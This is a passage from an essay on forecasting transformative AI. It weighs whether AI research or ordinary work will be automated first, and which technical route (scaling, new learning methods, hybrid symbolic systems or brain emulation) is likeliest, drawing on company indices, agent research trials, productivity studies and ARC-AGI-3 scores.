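2. Many of the results are easy to check. A new training method either lowers a model's loss for the same compute or does not, so developers can test an AI's work and also use the outcome to train it.
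3. AI companies want this work automated more than anyone else does, and they face the fewest obstacles. They already own the computers, understand the models' weaknesses, and need no customer's approval to use an unfinished tool.
4. Automated researchers then improve AI until it can do most other jobs.

Erdil and Barnett reject the third and fourth steps. They expect AI companies to earn more from ordinary work than from research, and they doubt that automated researchers could make much progress without many more chips. They also think a researcher's job requires more than the first two steps imply.

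### The case for ordinary work first

They set out their own argument in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*:

1. Formal research explains little of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Research contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, while about half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment.
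2. Ordinary work therefore offers more money. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and a company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit.
3. Automated AI researchers would run short of compute for their experiments, so they could not pull far ahead of the industries that make the chips.
4. Research jobs need many different skills. By the time AI has all of them, it will already have taken over a large share of routine jobs.

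To support the last premise, Erdil and Barnett took a US government list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. They judged that AI could do six of them, such as writing grant applications, by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

This is good evidence against PASTA arriving first, since PASTA has to cover medicine and every other science. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, where experiments run in a data centre that an agent can operate through software. Research-first forecasters can therefore accept the list but deny that it describes an AI company. Part of the premise still applies, because AI researchers also need to coordinate with colleagues and keep complicated projects on course for months. An AI that could do that could probably do many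 other office jobs too.

The growth figures also favour research over ordinary work once the cost of labour is counted. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in all labour raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in research. But 1% of all labour costs about 20 times as much as 1% of research labour. Per dollar of labour, research therefore adds about four times as much output, or somewhat less if the extra researchers also need equipment. While AI workers are scarce, society would gain most by putting them into research. Once they are abundant, ordinary work would absorb far more of them. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right that ordinary work will produce most of AI's total value, even if AI automates AI research first.

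Their point about who captures the benefit still matters, because companies decide where to use AI. An AI company that improves its own models probably keeps more of the gain than a typical company keeps from its research, at least until competitors catch up.

The order also depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI, and AI companies can do so faster than most. Ordinary jobs will be automated first only if AI can do them long before it can do research, or if it spreads through the economy unusually quickly.

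### How much of their own research have AI companies automated?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the index as one of three measurements meant to help the public follow AI development. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

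Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. Those models might overrate AI's contribution, and the records may omit thinking that nobody wrote down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. But if Anthropic rated both months the same way, overrating would have inflated both figures and could not by itself explain the rise.

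The index does not measure how much faster the research goes. If AI cut the human time needed by 90% on the 26% of work it leads, by half on another 64%, and not at all on the last 10%, the same staff could do about 2.2 times as much. Even if AI eliminated all the human time on the first two groups, the last 10% would limit the gain to a factor of ten. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic had already run into this limit, because Claude was writing code faster than people could review it.

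Staff surveys can also measure the gain, but their results depend heavily on how employees understand the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to explain what its fourfold figure means, and says it would be better for a third party to survey employees in the same way at every AI company.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant AI that does clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that the claim is based on OpenAI's own metrics. OpenAI used an automated classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

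The intern needed a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's next target, set for March 2028, is an automated researcher that would set its own research questions and need less human input.

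By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Several agents may work on the same problem, and some of their work fails.

Comparing teams within OpenAI is more informative about which work is automated first. Researchers' use of coding agents grew faster than other teams' did, although all of them work for a company that sells the tools. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments also saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. These are signs that automation is moving faster in AI research than in neighbouring office work. But agents have mostly taken over coding and troubleshooting, and people still decide what the code is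 for.

### Can an agent complete a research project?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on those decisions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

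Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for chips. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the original authors'. Their judgment was much worse. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent abandoned its early ideas after small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

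Both agents also received reviews from other AI systems. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they found most of the same faults, but this agent ran out of money in just over two days.

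Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, and it disclosed that some of its core members doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits that model's help with advanced AI research. OpenAI has also released GPT-6 Astra since then. Even so, slightly harsh grading would not explain scores this low. The team also underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

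The result counts against the second step of the research-first argument, at least for open-ended questions, where no score shows that a project is making no progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at AI companies depends on such questions rather than on steadily improving a known score. They list several projects in which agents reportedly beat people at improving a known score, including by speeding up the training of a small language model. But the evidence is mixed even for this kind of work, since METR's test on similar tasks found only small contributions.

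Agents might also learn better judgment. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts, so developers could in principle train agents to satisfy the AI reviewers. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

Some of the same researchers had earlier given a similar agent an ordinary software job, and it built and released an iPhone app by itself. This fits Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI will complete routine projects before research projects, but it does not show that companies will reorganise their work around such agents first.

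### What has changed outside the AI companies?

Programming is the best place to look for broad automation, because programmers took up AI early and leave public records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people whose use of AI elsewhere was unrecorded.

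Tools that complete a line of code as a person types raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps did not grow.

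Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks at the stages people still carry out, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. If a stage of production depended equally on code and human review, that elasticity would mean that doubling the code while review stayed the same would raise output by about 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

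The study covers public code and leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. It also does not show whether the new apps went unused because they were poor or because people had not found them yet.

An earlier estimate shows an even weaker link between AI's share of the work and total output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this raised developers' online code contributions by only 3.6%. The 3.6% increase is an average across all developers, while Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on people who had adopted particular tools, including newer and more capable ones.

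AI use is widespread in the rest of the economy, but its effects on firms seem limited so far. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 cites a finding that 40% of US employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. But few executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had yet seen any effect on their firms.

This is some evidence against Erdil and Barnett's view that several waves of disruptive automation will come before AI transforms science or growth. Those waves could still come first, but AI companies' researchers appear to rely on AI more heavily than most workers do. The bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found are equally a problem for the view that research will be automated first, because AI companies also have to review code, choose experiments and decide what to release. On this evidence, AI will most likely take over most of the engineering in AI research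 before it takes over most other jobs. It would then become able to run whole research projects at about the same time as it became able to do much other office work, and AI companies would use those abilities sooner than everyone else.

### Which signs should a forecaster watch?

| Order of events | Most useful indicators | Likely warning before transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI research first | Share of laboratory work that AI does without supervision; how often people have to step in; agents' results on unpublished research questions | Perhaps only months, and mainly visible inside AI companies |
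| Ordinary work first | Job losses and wages; AI's share of working hours; finished output, such as software that people use | Several years or even decades, visible to almost everyone |
| Both abilities together, but AI companies use them first | Agents' success on long, loosely specified projects in research and in other office jobs | Short for the technology, longer for its effects on the economy |

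If AI automates ordinary work first, forecasters can wait for economic data. Erdil and Barnett expect public opinion to change greatly before transformative AI arrives, because many people will already have lost work to machines. They think it is more important to track AI's ordinary computer skills than its performance at research. Governments would also have time to respond to early job losses before growth accelerated.

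If AI automates research first, employment and growth figures could look normal until very late, and the warning might be short. In Anthropic's index, the share of work led by Claude rose from at most 1% to about 25% between February and August, a roughly 35-fold increase in the odds. Another increase of that size in the odds would put the share above 90% by February 2027. This is a poor forecast, since the remaining work is probably harder and people would still supervise at AL4, but it shows how a measure can go from negligible to nearly complete between two annual surveys.

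Outsiders would have trouble seeing AI automate research. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only direct evidence from inside the companies can. It plans to let independent evaluators monitor measures such as its index, and OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to report their progress towards self-improving AI. Until such checks are routine, forecasters who expect research to be automated first must rely mostly on figures the companies choose to publish.

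The share of code that AI writes is one of the less useful figures among those, because it can approach 100% while people still make every important decision. The rate of human intervention on long tasks is harder to improve by producing more code. At OpenAI that rate is more than half, and it would have to fall a long way before a company could hand whole projects to AI.

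## Which technical route to transformative AI deserves the most weight?

The agents that Anthropic and OpenAI use in their own research all come from one technical route, in which companies train a large neural network on text, then train it further by rewarding good answers. If this route leads to transformative AI, forecasters can use trends in compute and benchmark scores to help estimate the date. If it stalls, the date depends on some other route, which those trends may not measure. The main alternatives are a new way of learning, a combination of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and a computer copy of a human brain.

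### Scaling up today's networks

In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano used "prosaic" to describe AGI that researchers could build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought a large enough network might reproduce the judgments people make without deliberating. Developers could then connect it to simple forms of memory and attention, and use reinforcement learning to train the whole system to think as well as a person. Cotra made a similar assumption in 2020 when she estimated the cost of training a brain-sized network with existing methods.

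To scale up, developers now enlarge *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict text, and add reinforcement learning afterwards. They also let the finished model compute more when it is used, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the later stages of training have begun to use more compute than pretraining. They think developers can probably scale by a few more orders of magnitude. Good human-written text may run out later this decade, but models could then learn from simulations and from their own attempts at tasks.

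Supporters of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge. Genewein and colleagues caution that searching blindly with more compute fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that most breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. A chess program that has learned to judge a position, for example, doesn't have to follow every line of play to the end. A forecast based on compute therefore also assumes that researchers will keep finding more efficient ways to search.

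### A new way of learning

Sutton himself does not expect language models to lead to general intelligence, because they learn mainly by imitating what people wrote. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, proposed agents that learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. The rewards would be based on measurements of the world, such as a student's exam results or a patient's heart rate, rather than on a person's opinion of the agent's answer.

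Ordinary networks are bad at learning for that long. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of picture. Its accuracy fell from as high as 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model. Regularly resetting a few little-used units kept the network able to learn. This was a real advance on one obstacle, though the tasks were far simpler than a job.

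Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, favours *world models*. These systems compress each scene in a video into a summary and learn to predict how the summary will change after an action, which is easier than predicting every pixel. To plan, a system predicts the results of several sequences of actions and picks the one that ends closest to its goal. In 2025, Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, plus about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

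On LeCun's view, systems trained mainly on text should be poor at physical tasks, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for controlling robots. But Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid. All nine steered it around a warehouse without a mistake, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Control software can also cause failures like these. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, new control software raised the success of one of OpenAI's Astra models at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model.

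Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the missing method to resemble how the brain learns. In his account, most of the brain, including the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life by fairly general rules. Older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards, through hunger, pain and social feelings. Someone who worked out those learning rules could build AI that learns as people do. Byrnes thinks this AI might need far less compute than today's largest models and could quickly go from unimpressive to superhuman.

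His route is the hardest of these to put a date on. By Carlsmith's estimate, researchers have had enough computing power for a brain-like system for years, so cheaper chips would not bring the discovery much closer. Benchmark scores would not give much warning either. Genewein and colleagues say true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict, but they think forecasters should not dismiss such shifts for that reason.

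### Networks combined with symbols

A symbolic system works with explicit rules and variables, as algebra does. The rule for adding *x* and *y* works for every pair of numbers, while a neural network that learned addition from examples may fail on numbers much longer than those it was trained on. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs both symbolic systems and neural networks. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed hybrid systems in which networks handle perception and learning, and symbolic parts store knowledge and reason with it.

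Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in 2024, is a clear example. A language model suggested points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic program deduced everything that followed from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from mathematical olympiads. A year later, however, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a separate deduction program.

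Much of the recent work on unfamiliar games also combines the two. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had language models write each game's rules as a computer program, check its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. They reported scores of 95% to 99% on a public set of games, though no one had independently verified them. Marcus can fairly say that explicit rules helped, but ordinary language models wrote the programs, so this kind of symbolic reasoning looks more like an addition to the scaling route than a competitor to it. His stronger claim, that AI needs built-in symbolic machinery designed by people, has less support.

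### Copying a brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how researchers might copy a mind without understanding how it thinks:

1. Preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with powerful microscopes.
2. Use software to trace every neuron and synapse in the images, and to work out how each one behaves.
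3. Run the resulting model on a computer, connected to a real or simulated body.

The computation needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons and 10^22 for a model that includes the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron. If the chemistry inside the cells matters too, the requirement could be 10^25. They estimated that a million dollars would buy enough computing power for these three levels in 2019, 2033 and 2044, respectively. Even the lowest figure is ten times the top of Carlsmith's main range, because an emulation has to reproduce how a particular brain works, while Carlsmith estimated the computation needed only to match the brain's capabilities.

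Brain mapping has improved a lot since then. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simple simulation, which correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and make the fly start feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million synapses, along with recordings of activity in many of the same neurons.

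A human brain is more than a million times that volume. The mouse images took up 1.6 petabytes, so scanning a whole human brain at the same rate would produce about 2 × 10^21 bytes. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strong each synapse is and how it changes as the animal learns. Nobody has yet mapped an entire mouse brain, so this route is unlikely to reach transformative AI first unless another kind of AI speeds it up.

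### Tests with unfamiliar puzzles

For years, sceptics of scaling could point to ARC, a test François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new rather than how much it knows. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI systems scored below 20% until 2024, while language models improved rapidly on other tests.

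The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each completed level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)^2, up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio ensures that an AI scores poorly if it tries everything until something works.

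A model's score also depends on its *harness*, the software that passes it the game and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, compares companies' models with a Standard harness that treats them all alike. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. These are the best scores on that harness:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
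| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Later in July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The last figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so companies' results still differ widely.

The rise is too large to be an artifact of the scoring. The Decoder described the human baseline at launch as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median of the players who finished a level, which is easier to match. But even if this baseline allowed 50% more actions, the formula would raise a score at most 2.25-fold, while the best score rose more than 100-fold.

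Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even on the games it solved. Astra kept notes in its own code-like shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves to make in what order. It also did better with more computation at the time of use, scoring 38.6% at its medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at its highest. The highest setting also cost less to run than the medium one, probably because Astra made fewer useless moves. However, Astra did better with no reasoning than at the lowest reasoning setting.

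These results are strong evidence that large networks can do more than repeat patterns from their training, but weaker evidence that AI can do most jobs. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. A player never has to decide which problem is worth solving, remember what happened last month or avoid a mistake that would hurt someone. ARC Prize is developing a fourth version, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

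Some of the rise may also come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic could have done this, since it developed Opus 5 after the test's format was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less. It stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move because the mechanics were common, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that earlier versions of the test had become vulnerable to the same problem because developers produced training data aimed at them.

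### Learning on the job, data and reliability

Sceptics now most often object that language models do not learn from experience after training. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but very valuable a year later, whereas a model's parameters stay fixed however long it works. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough for a beginner to play well at the first attempt.

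Supporters of scaling reply that better memory may be enough. When ARC Prize let Astra use OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves, its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that one model's score with these features should not be compared with another's score without them to measure progress between models. But Astra's own two scores show that much of its trouble came from losing its earlier reasoning between moves, a problem its developers could fix without a new method of learning.

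That only covers memory within one game. A company could extend that memory by training each new model on what thousands of copies of the last one had learned, which no human workforce can do. Such a model would still be slow to pick up the habits of one office. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives several reasons AGI could arrive later than he expects, including that it might need a kind of memory that improvised notes cannot replace.

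A related objection is that networks need too much data. Children hear fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, over 100,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat understates children's data, because they also learn from what they see. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes of visual data, at least as much as the text used to train a large language model. This supports his case more than the case for scaling, because it suggests that text leaves out most of what a child learns from.

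The usual answer is that a company pays for the data once and can then make any number of copies of the model, which learn new tasks from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 supports this, since it measures how much experience a model needs after training. Yet a better method might need much less training data. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored about 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. The network can only solve these puzzles, so it doesn't rival large models and only suggests that such a method is possible. Data efficiency will matter most in work where examples are rare, such as running a company or starting a new field of science.

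Reliability is also a serious problem for long jobs. A system that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. LeCun has used this kind of calculation to argue that models which produce one word after another must eventually go wrong. The calculation assumes that the model never corrects itself, but reasoning models do check and revise their work. A model that caught nine out of ten of its mistakes would finish the same job 90% of the time. Time horizons could not have grown as they have if errors simply accumulated.

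AI's weaknesses have become harder to describe as it has improved. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. He thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors. None of the objections has stopped progress so far. The one most likely to require a new method is the lack of continual learning, because writing better notes does not change what a network can do.

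### Were reasoning models a new paradigm?

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

This is a strong majority, but the question is ambiguous. People who expected developers to reach AGI by adding long-term memory to language models could have agreed with the 76%, as could people who thought the whole approach would never lead to AGI. Genewein and colleagues also report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough, yet they think AGI may be possible within a decade. They distinguish *evolutions* of the current approach, such as better memory or continual learning, from *paradigm shifts*, such as completely new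 architectures. The survey also took place only six months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify. They succeeded where larger pretraining runs had not, so a sceptic who had said that GPT-4's successors would need something besides more text and more parameters was right. By Chollet's account, scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored over 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

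However, reasoning models are still transformers, developers still start by pretraining them on text, and reinforcement learning is decades old. Christiano's 2016 essay already included reinforcement learning. Astral Codex Ten calls the arrival of reasoning models a kink in the trend, too small to show up on the scale of Cotra's model. Reasoning models were an evolution under the distinction that Genewein and colleagues draw.

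That seems the better description, but if supporters of scaling count every successful addition as more of the same, nothing could prove them wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by deciding beforehand what would count as a new route. One reasonable test is whether developers can add the method to existing models. If they can, trends in compute and benchmarks will probably still be useful, but those trends may be of little use if developers have to start again with a different kind of system, as they would for Byrnes's brain-like AI.

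Whether reasoning models count as scaling or as a new paradigm affects the forecast date less than the argument over it suggests. If they are a continuation of scaling, then scaling has already overcome an obstacle that many people thought would stop it. If they are a new paradigm, researchers found it less than two years after ChatGPT appeared and might find the next one as quickly. Karnofsky similarly suggested in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that AI had changed paradigms more often before 2012 because it was making less progress. Researchers have little reason to abandon a method while it works, but many will look for another if it stops working.

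### Combining the routes into one timeline

Scaling deserves the most weight. Scaling here includes both additions to existing models and hybrid systems that use language models to write and run code. It is the only route that has produced steady improvement across many kinds of intellectual work, and it gets most of the money. A new learning method comes next, because nobody knows whether developers can add continual learning to today's networks. Brain emulation deserves the least weight.

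An invented example shows how such weights produce a timeline. Each weight is the probability that a route will be the *first* to produce transformative AI. The other columns show the probability that, if the route is first, it will have produced transformative AI by a given year.

| Route | Weight | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, with additions | 60% | 30% | 60% | 85% | 95% |
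| New learning method | 30% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Brain emulation | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Combined | 100% | 19.5% | 42% | 67% | 85% |

To get the combined figure for 2035, multiply each chance by its weight and add the results:

0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 0% = 42%

The combined median is about 2038, compared with about 2033 for scaling alone. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from scaling to the new learning method would delay the combined median to about 2041. The median would hardly change if brain emulation took another century, because that route contributes almost nothing before 2040.

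Mixtures like this tend to have a long tail of late dates, and Alexander's forecast does too. He gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Going from 25% to 50% takes seven years and going from 50% to 75% takes 11, partly because he allows that the current approach might stall.

Discovering that another route is possible has a different effect from moving weight between routes. Suppose the three routes together have a 42% chance of success by 2035, and a fourth has an independent 10% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

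1 − 0.58 × 0.90 = 47.8%

As with Cotra's anchors, an extra route cannot lower the chance that at least one works, provided it does not reduce the others' chances. If companies moved chips and researchers from scaling to the new route, and the original three routes' combined chance fell from 42% to 34%, the total would be 1 − 0.66 × 0.90, or 40.6%, and the date would be slightly later. Moving weight away from scaling can also make the forecast later, as it did in the table, but in that case the forecaster has become less confident that scaling will work and has not found another route.

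Progress on one route can also speed up the others. AI that falls short of transforming the economy might still be good enough to discover a new learning method or to trace neurons in images of a brain. Genewein and colleagues expect this effect once AGI exists, and weaker systems could produce some of it earlier. If so, and scaling failed in the early 2030s, forecasters would not go back to the dates they would have given for the other routes in 2020, because researchers would have far more capable tools.
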